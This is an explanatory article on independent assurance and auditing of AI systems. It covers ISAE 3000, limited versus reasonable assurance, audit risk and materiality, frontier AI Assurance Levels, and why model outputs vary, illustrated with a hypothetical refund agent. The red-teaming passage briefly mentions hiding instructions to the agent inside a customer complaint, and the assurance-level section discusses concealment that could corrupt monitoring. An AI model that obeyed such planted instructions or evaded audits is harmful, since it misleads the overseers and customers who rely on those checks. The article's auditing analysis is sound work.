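# Assurance and auditing of non-deterministic AI systems

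## What an assurance engagement is

In assurance and auditing of AI systems, independent examiners check claims about those systems for people who cannot check the claims themselves. Suppose a company claims that its AI system rarely makes a certain mistake. A buyer has to decide whether to use the system, an insurer what to charge for covering it, and a regulator may have to decide whether to step in. All three depend on the word of a company that gains if they believe it. Developers rarely give outsiders the access needed to check, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, and many outsiders would lack the skill to use it. Trying the system a few times is of limited help because many AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs.

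Investors and lenders had this problem with company accounts long before it arose with AI. They wanted someone other than the managers to examine the figures and sign a report, because managers prepare the accounts and usually gain when those accounts look healthy. The practice later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), applies it to AI. It separates the problem of finding out reliably whether a system deserves trust from the problem of communicating that finding in a form outsiders can use.

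For example, a retailer might use an AI agent to decide 1,000,000 refund requests a month. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, in this case the shop's order records and payment system. The retailer claims that at most 1 decision in 1,000 breaches its refund policy. Even if that is true, the agent could make 1,000 wrong decisions a month, paying some refunds that the policy forbids and refusing others that customers were owed. An insurer is considering covering the retailer's losses from these mistakes, and a consumer-protection regulator is worried about the refusals. Neither has the decision logs, and the retailer wants the error rate to look low.

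### The five elements

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about a subject matter, measures it against criteria and reports a conclusion for others to rely on. Many people call this work an audit, and financial audits are one kind. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes ISAE 3000, the international standard for matters other than historical financial statements. National bodies republish it for their members, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015). The IAASB (2021) lists five elements in its framework for all assurance engagements: a three-party relationship, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

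CDEI adopted the same five elements for AI. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that people working on AI audits should stop redesigning this structure and work on the criteria instead. Brown writes for BABL AI, an AI audit firm with a stake in the answer, but the structure fits the refund agent fairly well.

An assurance engagement involves three parties. The responsible party is responsible for the thing under examination. In this example it is the retailer, which wrote the refund policy and deployed the agent, even if it rents the underlying model from a developer. The practitioner is the outside firm that examines the claim, and the intended users are the insurer and the regulator. Under ISAE 3000 the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work. The retailer may commission the work, though this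 raises questions about independence. It may also use the report, but it should not be the only user. The responsible party and the intended users can belong to the same company. *The five elements*, a short guide from the accountants' institute ICAEW, gives the example of a board that wants assurance about operations for which management is responsible.

Accountants call an engagement an attestation engagement if the retailer's analysts count the breaches and the practitioner examines their figure, and a direct engagement if the practitioner does the counting. The refund case is most naturally an attestation because the retailer has already made a claim. A specialist technical firm could do the counting in place of the retailer's analysts, an arrangement that Brown also describes for AI systems. But if the practitioner produces the figure, the engagement is not an attestation, even if the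 retailer later signs a statement accepting responsibility for it.

An assurance engagement needs a subject matter that people can identify and measure consistently. For the retailer, it is the agent's decisions on refund requests over a stated period. The retailer's statement that at most 1 in 1,000 of these decisions breaches the policy is the result of measuring them. In an attestation, the practitioner concludes on whether that statement is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change what the insurer or the regulator would decide. If the retailer claimed only that the agent is "trustworthy", the practitioner would have nothing to measure. The conclusion covers only the chosen subject matter, so a favourable report on refund decisions is not evidence that the agent protects customers' data.

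A company can exploit those boundaries. The retailer might submit only its small, simple refunds for examination and not mention the expensive ones. The guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition describes a similar case, in which a company seeks assurance on its successful environmental programmes but leaves more significant, less favourable ones unreported. Before accepting such work, the practitioner may need to consider whether information about the chosen part would meet the users' needs.

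**The criteria** are the benchmarks for the measurement, and under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A vague description of expectations is not enough. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, with different results for the same customers. For AI, Brown argues that an auditor can examine whether a hiring system's selection rates across demographic groups stay within a defined tolerance, but cannot audit the claim that the system "is fair".

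The retailer's criteria are its written refund policy, a set of rules for counting breaches, and the limit of 1 in 1,000. In writing the counting rules, the retailer must decide, for example, whether a correct refund that arrives two days late is a breach. If the policy allows returns "in reasonable condition", two competent people may disagree about the same photograph of a scuffed shoe, which would make the criteria unreliable. If the retailer counts wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals, the figure may satisfy the insurer, but it leaves out what the regulator cares about. The users must also be able to see the criteria, since a breach rate means little to someone who does not know what counts as a breach.

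Where criteria suit only part of the subject matter, the practitioner can report on that part alone. The retailer's practitioner could cover the decisions that depend on dates and receipts and leave out discretionary goodwill refunds, provided the report makes this limit clear. Brown observes that most criteria for AI systems still come from a single engagement rather than a recognised standards body, so practitioners have to do more themselves to judge whether the criteria are good enough.

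Accountants call the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness. For the refund agent, the practitioner might grade a sample of past decisions against the policy, send the agent new test requests, and examine controls (measures that prevent, detect or correct failures), such as a cap on how much the agent can pay out without human approval. Records of which version was running would also matter, because even a thousand carefully graded decisions from an older version may be poor evidence about the current one. All this evidence will ordinarily be persuasive rather than conclusive.

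The practitioner decides which procedures to perform and how far to take them, and must weigh evidence both for and against the claim. The practitioner must also ask the client to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The retailer's proposed terms might restrict the work, for example by withholding the logs for every refund above $200. If the practitioner expects the restrictions to prevent any conclusion, the practitioner should not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

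In the written report, the practitioner names the criteria, summarises the work, describes any significant limits on the measurement, and gives a signed and dated conclusion. The practitioner also states whether the conclusion provides reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, or limited assurance, which is lower. For the retailer, a favourable conclusion might be that its statement about the month's refund decisions is correct in all material respects. If the practitioner finds that the statement is materially wrong, or cannot get enough evidence to tell, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, explicitly decline to conclude, or withdraw where the law allows. The insurer can rely on the report for little beyond the matter and period it covers.

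### Other work that people call an audit

Outside accountancy, these terms are used loosely. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) defines an AI audit broadly enough to include examinations by a company's own staff, and suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" might be a better name when a product team checks its own system. Under ISAE 3000, however, a product team's check of its own system cannot be assurance. Practitioners who follow the IAASB framework must not use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on other kinds of work. An executive at the accounting-software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is often a regulated term.

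The looseness matters more now that governments and companies are promising audits. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. How far outsiders can rely on the results will depend on what the auditors examine, which criteria they use, and whether they publish a conclusion.

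**A developer's own test** measures a system against requirements set in advance. The retailer's data team could run 50,000 old requests through the agent and count the breaches. It might well do this better than any outsider, since it knows the system and has all the logs. The retailer's managers can reasonably use the result to decide whether to launch, but the insurer would be getting the number from a party that wants its business. Brown places assurance in a layer above testing, where an independent practitioner applies judgement to the evidence that tests produce. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner may therefore examine the data team's figures.

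**A red-team exercise** is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. The testers might forge receipts or hide instructions to the agent inside a customer complaint. Engineers can use the list of successful attacks to fix the system, and the list can also show the insurer that a certain kind of fraud is possible. But the testers pick cases where they expect trouble, so nobody can infer the error rate for ordinary refund decisions from the results. If 12 out of 200 attacks succeed, it doesn't follow that 6% of ordinary decisions are wrong, and if all 200 fail, it doesn't follow that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even if the testers are completely independent, the exercise gives them no basis for a conclusion about the retailer's claim.

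**A certification** comes closer to assurance. An independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met a standard. A buyer may rely on the certificate for whatever that standard covers, but may assume it covers more. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, is evidence that the retailer has policies and a process for handling risk. The retailer could hold one even if its agent got one decision in fifty wrong, because the certifier has not measured the agent's decisions. A certificate for a product could cover its behaviour if the standard contained a measurable limit. A buyer cannot tell from the label which kind of certificate it is. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched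 an "assurance certification" for AI systems and agents. A buyer would still need to know its criteria, the evidence and the form of the conclusion.

**An agreed-upon-procedures report** is the easiest of these to mistake for assurance, because the same accounting firm may produce both. The client and the practitioner agree on exact steps, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the facts. Suppose the retailer has a firm draw 500 of last month's decisions at random, compare each with the policy's rules on dates and receipts, and list the mismatches. If the firm finds 3 mismatches, it reports only those. Under the External Reporting Board's *Agreed-upon Procedures Engagements* (2021), the New Zealand edition of the international standard, the practitioner gives no opinion, does not represent that the steps were appropriate, and warns that further steps might have revealed other matters.

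Another practitioner must be able to reproduce the findings, so a procedure such as "review whether the refunds were reasonable" would not qualify. The standard code of ethics does not require the practitioner to be independent for this kind of work, although a law or a contract may. The practitioner must still refuse the job if the procedures are plainly wrong for its purpose. One warning sign is that the procedures were selected to bias the reader.

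The users draw their own conclusions, which can suit readers who know how to interpret raw findings. Regulators, funding bodies and creditors all use such reports, according to the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400 (Revised)*. An insurer with its own statisticians would notice that 3 in 500 is six times the retailer's limit, then have to work out how far to rely on a sample of 500. A customer who saw only that a well-known firm had "checked" the refund agent would probably misunderstand what that meant.

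In **a government inspection**, officials check whether a company complies with the law, and the regulator can rely on their findings when it decides whether to act. Inspectors can often demand documents that a private practitioner has to request. The examiner and the main user are the same body, which ISAE 3000 does not allow, and the benchmark is the law rather than the retailer's claim. If the refund policy denies customers rights that consumer law gives them, the retailer would fail the inspection even if the agent applied the policy without error. If the inspectors take no action, the insurer learns only that they saw no reason to act on what they examined, which may not have included the breach rate.

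## What reasonable assurance means

An insurer who reads a favourable report on the refund agent will want to know how sure the practitioner was. Most full audits provide "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing. The standard definition is in IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), which calls the practitioner the auditor. The auditor obtains reasonable assurance by gathering enough good evidence to reduce audit risk "to an acceptably low level". Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a favourable opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. ISA 200 does not quantify "acceptably low".

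ISAE 3000 calls the same idea "engagement risk" and applies it to subject matters such as refund decisions. American auditors of listed companies use nearly the same definition. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) gives two reasons why their assurance is not absolute: the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the mandatory yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, defines a reasonable level of assurance as "high but not absolute". Auditors must reach that level for each legal obligation they examine, whether they find that the platform complied or not. The regulation has no lower level of assurance, so auditors who cannot reach either conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why in the report.

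### Limited assurance

ISAE 3000 also has a lower level, limited assurance, in which the auditor accepts a greater risk of missing a material error and does less work. The assurance must still be meaningful, which in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition means it is likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance ranges from just above that level to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can be based on very different amounts of work.

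For the refund agent, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the retailer's analysts, compare the breach rate from quarter to quarter and regrade a small number of decisions. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to examine how the retailer designed its controls and whether it uses them, and regrade a much larger sample. If the breach rate jumped and nobody could explain why, the auditor might have to investigate further even in a limited engagement.

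With reasonable assurance, the auditor could write, "In our opinion, the retailer's statement that at most 1 in 1,000 refund decisions breached its policy is, in all material respects, fairly stated." With limited assurance, the auditor would write something like, "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the retailer's statement is materially wrong." In the first case the auditor vouches for the statement, while in the second the auditor reports only that the work done gave no reason to doubt it, so the reader has to know how much work that was. If the auditor regraded only 50 decisions, for example, there would be about a 60% chance of finding no breaches even if the agent got 1 in 100 wrong. For this reason, a limited assurance report ordinarily describes the work in more detail.

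The retailer is held to the same criteria under limited assurance as under reasonable assurance. The threshold for a material error is also the same, because it depends on what the users need to know. Only the chance of missing a material error is higher. Limited assurance may not be meaningful where a wrong conclusion would seriously harm the users. An insurer about to cover losses on 12 million refund decisions a year is probably in that position.

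Accountants have disagreed about whether to have levels of assurance at all. In the early 2000s FEE, a federation of European accountancy bodies, urged standard setters to reject the distinction between "high" and "moderate" assurance and base every standard on reasonable assurance. Auditors would explain any limits on their work and try to make users understand that what is reasonable depends on the context and the subject matter. The objection still has some force, because readers learn little from the word "limited" or "moderate" alone on the cover of a report.

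### The audit risk model

To plan their work, many auditors split audit risk into parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For the refund agent, inherent risk is the chance that the retailer's statement would be materially wrong if the retailer had no relevant controls. Control risk is the chance that the retailer's controls fail to prevent such an error, or to catch and correct it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. The auditor directly influences only detection risk, by choosing what to test and how much.

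Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. The refund policy leaves room for interpretation and the agent may answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor assumes the worst and sets inherent risk at 100%. The retailer's staff recheck some decisions every week and correct the count. After testing this review, the auditor judges that it would miss a material error half the time, which makes control risk 50%. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 0.10, or 10%, so the auditor needs procedures that would catch a material error nine times out of ten. If the weekly review were worthless, control risk would be 100% and detection risk could be no higher than 5%. If the review missed only one material error in five, detection risk could be as high as 25%.

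The model leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the auditor rejects a correct statement. IFAC treats that risk as ordinarily insignificant in financial audits. It may matter more here, because a grader (the person or program that decides whether a refund decision was a breach) could misread the policy and report breaches that never happened. The EU regulation defines audit risk broadly enough to include this mistake.

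The result is only as accurate as the risk assessments behind it, which ISA 200 describes as a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". Auditors may express the risks in percentages or in words, and the formula is optional. Nobody has records of thousands of similar refund agents to show whether control risk is 50% or 65%. If it were 65% and detection risk stayed at 10%, audit risk would be 6.5%.

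A more serious criticism is that the factors are not independent. The multiplication works if detection risk means the chance of missing the errors that got past the retailer's controls. It fails if the auditor uses the average miss rate for all errors, because errors that one check misses are often the kind that another misses. For example, the retailer might use a language model to review the agent's decisions, and the auditor might use the same model to grade the sample. Both reviews would probably misread the same vague clause about returns "in reasonable condition". If the auditor's procedures miss 10% of material errors in general but 40% of those that the retailer's review has already missed, audit risk is 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which is four times what the auditor planned. Inherent risk and control risk can also be correlated, since a company that writes a vague policy may also be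 careless about checking how the agent applies it.

The model is still useful for planning because it leads the auditor to test more where the client's own checks are weak. The European Commission uses the same logic without the formula. A platform's auditor must assess all three risks for each obligation before starting work, and update the assessment if new evidence changes it. For applications built on large language models, the auditor should first examine the platform's controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

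### Materiality

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change what users decide. If the retailer's analysts counted 800 breaches in a month, the insurer and the regulator probably wouldn't care if the true number was 815, but they would if it was 3,000. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is the tolerable failure rate, the highest rate at which the claim still counts as met. Small errors can add up to a material one, so an auditor may plan the work around a stricter threshold than the one that matters to users.

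Adding up failures doesn't make sense when they are of different kinds. Suppose that in one month the agent overpays customers 900 times, by a few cents each time, and once emails a file of customers' addresses and order histories to a stranger. That makes 901 failures in 1,000,000 decisions, which is within the limit, but this count gives the leak the same weight as one overpayment. Measuring the failures in money isn't much better, because the overpayments come to less than $100 but nobody knows in advance what the leak will cost.

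Under ISAE 3000, the auditor can weigh qualitative factors, such as how many people a failure affects and whether it breaks the law. The leak is far worse than the overpayments on both of these. But the retailer's claim covers only breaches of its refund policy, so if that policy doesn't mention customer data, the leak is not an error in the claim. The auditor could properly conclude that the claim is fairly stated, though they would have to consider whether to tell the retailer's board or others about the leak.

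It is better for the retailer to make separate claims, one about the error rate on refunds and another that the agent sent no customer data to the wrong person. The auditor could then give a conclusion on each. ISAE 3000 allows this, and the conclusions can be at different levels of assurance. A random sample of refunds would almost certainly miss a single leak in a million decisions, so for the second claim the auditor would mainly look at whether the agent can open other customers' records.

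ISAE 3000 and the EU regulation differ on how separate findings combine into an overall opinion. If a company complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks one, ISAE 3000 leaves it to the auditor's judgement whether the company complied as a whole. Under the stricter EU regulation, a negative conclusion on any legal obligation makes the overall opinion on those obligations negative. The auditor must also state a materiality threshold for each obligation, in words or in numbers. The EU approach seems safer for AI agents with rare but serious failures, because a leak is serious no matter how many refunds the agent handles correctly.

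### Whether reasonable assurance is a probability

A percentage attached to reasonable assurance could refer to any of three probabilities, so anyone who gives one has to say which they mean. In the worked example, the audit risk of 5% is the chance, before the audit begins, that the retailer's statement is materially wrong and the auditor misses it. The insurer already has a favourable report and wants to know how likely it is that this report is wrong. Out of 100 such engagements, the retailer's statement would be materially wrong in 50, and the auditor would miss the error in 5 of those. The other 50 statements would be right, and all 50 would get favourable reports if the auditor never raises a false alarm. So 5 out of 55 favourable reports would be wrong, or about 9%, and the insurer can be about 91% certain that the statement is right, not 95%. A retailer that knew its statement was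 false would have a 10% chance of getting it past the auditor.

The case for putting a number on reasonable assurance is still good. The retailer's claim is a number, and the insurer has to set a premium. A stated figure would make audits easier to compare and give clients and regulators something to hold the auditor to. According to Compliance Week, many critics of audit reports think "reasonable assurance" leaves "too much wiggle room".

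Standard setters have declined to put a number on reasonable assurance. ISAE 3000 describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". It is hard to quantify partly because auditors combine different kinds of evidence. An auditor can calculate what a random sample shows about the breach rate, but has no comparable way to calculate how much assurance an interview with the data team adds.

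They have also been reluctant to change the definition. When the IAASB last clarified ISA 200, some respondents strongly urged it to mention the inherent limitations of an audit in the definition of reasonable assurance. The board declined because it thought that even minor changes would raise questions about whether it meant to change the nature of reasonable assurance, and that a proper re-examination would need wide consultation (*Basis for Conclusions*, 2008). This is a reason for caution, but the phrase remains unclear.

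If the report doesn't give a number, the insurer cannot tell whether the auditor accepted a risk of 2% or 15%, and two firms could use the same words for both. But the insurer may mistake a number that is partly guesswork for a measurement, and forget that it also depends on complete logs and correct grading. A sensible compromise would be to give numbers for what the auditor measured, such as the highest breach rate consistent with the sample, and describe the rest in words. The EU rules go some way towards this by requiring auditors to justify their sample size and sampling method in the report, and the regulation's preamble suggests giving a margin of error as one option.

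### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a separate scale for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The scale would not cover the retailer, which only deploys such a system, but it could cover the developer of the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company like the retailer is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model or system.

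| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots already complete |
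| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
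| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections of sites | Verification of hardware; several audit teams working independently; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They take most of what the company tells them at face value, so they can't rule out concealment. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and can catch sloppy practice or cherry-picked test results. But they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they could miss a secret training run. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, though perhaps not a scheme that corrupts the monitoring itself. AAL-4 should hold up even against a well-funded company that is trying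 hard to cheat, unless the company finds a completely new way to do so. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the US and China on AI safety. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The scale does not map exactly onto limited and reasonable assurance. AAL-1 is labelled "limited assurance", and its sample conclusion ("we found no evidence that...") has the same negative form. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens it to the external evaluations that AI labs already use, and Brundage and colleagues accept that standards in some other fields would not count it as an audit. No level is labelled "reasonable". AAL-3 is probably the closest, because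 its conclusion is "highly likely to be true" and the auditor allows for deception, just as a financial auditor has to consider fraud as well as honest error. AAL-4 goes beyond reasonable assurance as accountants understand it, since a financial auditor has no power of search and does not have to be an expert in forged documents.

The match is poor partly because a higher AAL means both that the auditor is more confident and that the audit covers more of the company. Accountants treat confidence and scope separately, so an auditor can have reasonable assurance about a single narrow claim. In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one system. This work could well provide reasonable assurance on those two points, even though AAL-2 provides only "moderate" assurance.

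Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for early pilots. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for audit pilots at AVERI, the nonprofit he founded to promote such audits. The goal is to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". The dates and costs given for the top two levels are forecasts rather than trial results.

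## Why the outputs of AI systems vary, and whether that rules out an audit

Suppose the refund agent approves a customer's request on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday. Anyone who tested it only on Monday would have reported that it approves such requests. Whether this variation makes an audit impossible, as some people think, depends partly on where the variation comes from and partly on what the auditor wants to conclude.

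### Where the variation comes from

Some of it is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The operator controls the draw with a setting called temperature. If token i has the score yᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

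P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Suppose an agent is about to write its decision, with a 70% probability of "approve" and a 30% probability of "refuse" at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "approve" to about 84%, and that probability approaches 100% as the temperature nears 0. At exactly 0, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score.

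That ought to make the output the same every time, but often it doesn't, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.

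Rounding alone wouldn't cause variation if the computer always added in the same order. But providers save money by processing many customers' requests in one batch, and the programs on their graphics processors (GPUs) choose the fastest way to split up a sum for that size of batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program adds four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d) when the batch is small and as a + b + c + d when it is larger. So the last digits of the agent's scores can depend on how busy the server is. The server's results would repeat if every customer sent the same requests at the same moments, but a single customer can't control that.

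These differences are tiny, and they matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, which changed the word. After that, the model is continuing a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that when pairs of runs were compared, hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference and almost none matched straight after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. This suggests that rounding will seldom change a clear-cut refund decision but could well change a borderline one.

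The customer may also be reaching a different model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may also replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone. An outside tester who gets two different answers usually can't tell whether the same model wrote both.

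Finally, the agent's input includes the date, the earlier conversation, the order record and any passages of the refund policy the software has retrieved, as well as the customer's message. If the courier's tracking page changes from "in transit" to "delivered" overnight, the agent should answer the same message differently the next day. This isn't strictly non-determinism, because the input has changed, but it looks like non-determinism to anyone who recorded only the message. Small differences can also build up when an agent works over many steps.

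### How much outputs differ

Thinking Machines Lab asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". An auditor would not care about that difference, since both are correct.

Other differences change the answer. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports on five models, each run ten times on each of eight tasks at a temperature of 0. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. In one test on college mathematics, GPT-4o never worded its response to a question identically in all ten runs, but it gave the same final answer every time on half the questions. The 70-point gap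 sometimes quoted from this paper compares two hypothetical runs, one made up of the best answer to every question and the other of the worst.

Newer models vary too. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and Amazon's. The models judged whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement. Each of the 14 deployments received the same 70 requests five times a day for two days. All 14 varied in some way, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one request. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests within a single day, and on 23 it cited different passages as evidence. Its five verdicts on one request were one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine".

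Most of these deployments did not run at temperature 0, because eight rejected the setting and the four from Google ignored it. The service used to access a model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at 0, and its full output changed on 31 requests through Anthropic's own service but on only 2 through Amazon's. An auditor who records only the model's name has therefore not identified what was tested.

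### Reproducible inference

Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42 at best. Within a year, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, had deterministic modes built on this idea.

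At first these modes slowed systems considerably. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24% to 36% less text per second, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with this kind of method. Newer systems lose less speed. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 system generates text in the normal way, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any tokens that don't match. An operator can switch it on for single requests, such as those in a safety audit. When 1 request in 11 needed it, the server lost less than 3% of its speed. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues reported in November that their system takes 4% to 17% longer per token than normal settings, and *EigenAI* (2026) gives a figure of about 1.8%. Cowan, who heads AI and data science innovation at the bank NatWest, wrote in 2025 that guaranteed deterministic output was "complex and expensive to achieve in practice".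 It is still complex, but these smaller slowdowns make expense a much weaker objection.

The guarantees are narrower than the word "deterministic" suggests. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four set-ups of the vLLM and SGLang modes. With one small model, three of the four gave identical scores in every test, but with another model all four had mismatches. Their own system, which comes with a mathematical proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but a proof of this kind covers only a fixed model and configuration. Suzuki built a complete document-checking system that produced 776 identical assessments on every rerun, but the outputs changed on a different type of GPU. Scanning and retrieval also needed separate fixes. A retailer that rents its model from a provider can't make any of these changes itself.

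A system can be reproducible and still be wrong, as when an agent wrongly refuses the same request every time. Deterministic inference mainly helps an auditor replay a disputed decision or see exactly which decisions changed after an update. The auditor still has to try just as many different requests.

### What people confuse with non-determinism

A deterministic agent could approve a refund for "sneakers" and refuse one for "trainers" because it is sensitive to wording, treating inputs with the same meaning differently. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) was designed to separate this sensitivity from non-determinism. The study put 15 questions about bird flu to each model 30 times, then did the same with five variants of each question.

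Drift is change over time in the system, its inputs or its surroundings. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict all five times on each day, but its verdict on one or two requests changed between the first day and the second. Its verdicts would have looked stable in a one-day test. Opacity means that people can't explain a particular output by examining the system's internal workings, and even a deterministic neural network can be opaque.

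Randomness is often a smaller problem for auditors than the number of possible inputs. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time. Nobody can predict the next toss, but the coin is easy to audit. An auditor who tosses it 10,000 times should get between about 2,910 and 3,090 heads in 19 out of 20 such tests. Now suppose a printed table has a trillion entries that nobody has read, one for each request a customer could make. The table is deterministic because the same request always gets the same answer. An auditor who checks a million entries at random can estimate the share of wrong ones quite well. But if a single entry pays $10,000 to anyone who types a certain sentence, the auditor has a one in a million chance of finding it. The share of wrong entries could also differ greatly from the share of wrong decisions, because customers use some entries much more than others.

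A refund agent may give different answers to the same request, and the probability of each answer is unknown and depends on the request. Deterministic inference fixes the answer to each request, but there are still too many possible requests to check them all.

### The argument from repeatability

Cowan writes that the statistical behaviour of AI systems makes them harder to reproduce and audit, but concludes that checking them means measuring their reliability across samples. Cowan therefore accepts only part of the argument that nobody can audit these systems because an audit must be repeatable and their outputs are not.

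The first premise is true of the audit's procedure and conclusion. A second competent auditor who follows the same method should normally reach the same conclusion, but this doesn't require each output to repeat. Suppose two firms each grade a random sample of 20,000 refund decisions, and one finds 7 breaches while the other finds 11. A breach rate at the retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 20 breaches, and both counts are far enough below that to support the retailer's claim.

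The retailer's claim is about decisions the agent made in a past period, so a second auditor can take the same decisions from the logs and grade them again without rerunning the agent. Variation becomes a problem only when the auditor sends the agent new requests or draws conclusions about future decisions.

The second premise is mistaken because the distribution of outputs can be predictable even when single outputs are not. If a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a month, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a breach, the monthly number of breaches will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 months out of 20, though nobody could say in advance which customers would be affected. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. With random sampling off (a temperature of 0), one model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage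 points across 12 hardware and batch settings. When they turned random sampling on and averaged 64 runs, the standard deviation was below 1 point for all four models they tested, though across only six settings. Averaging over many outputs made the score more repeatable, even though each output was randomly sampled.

Rates can be steady even without much averaging. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), accuracy across five complete runs had a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 points. The paper also warns against mistaking low variability for correctness.

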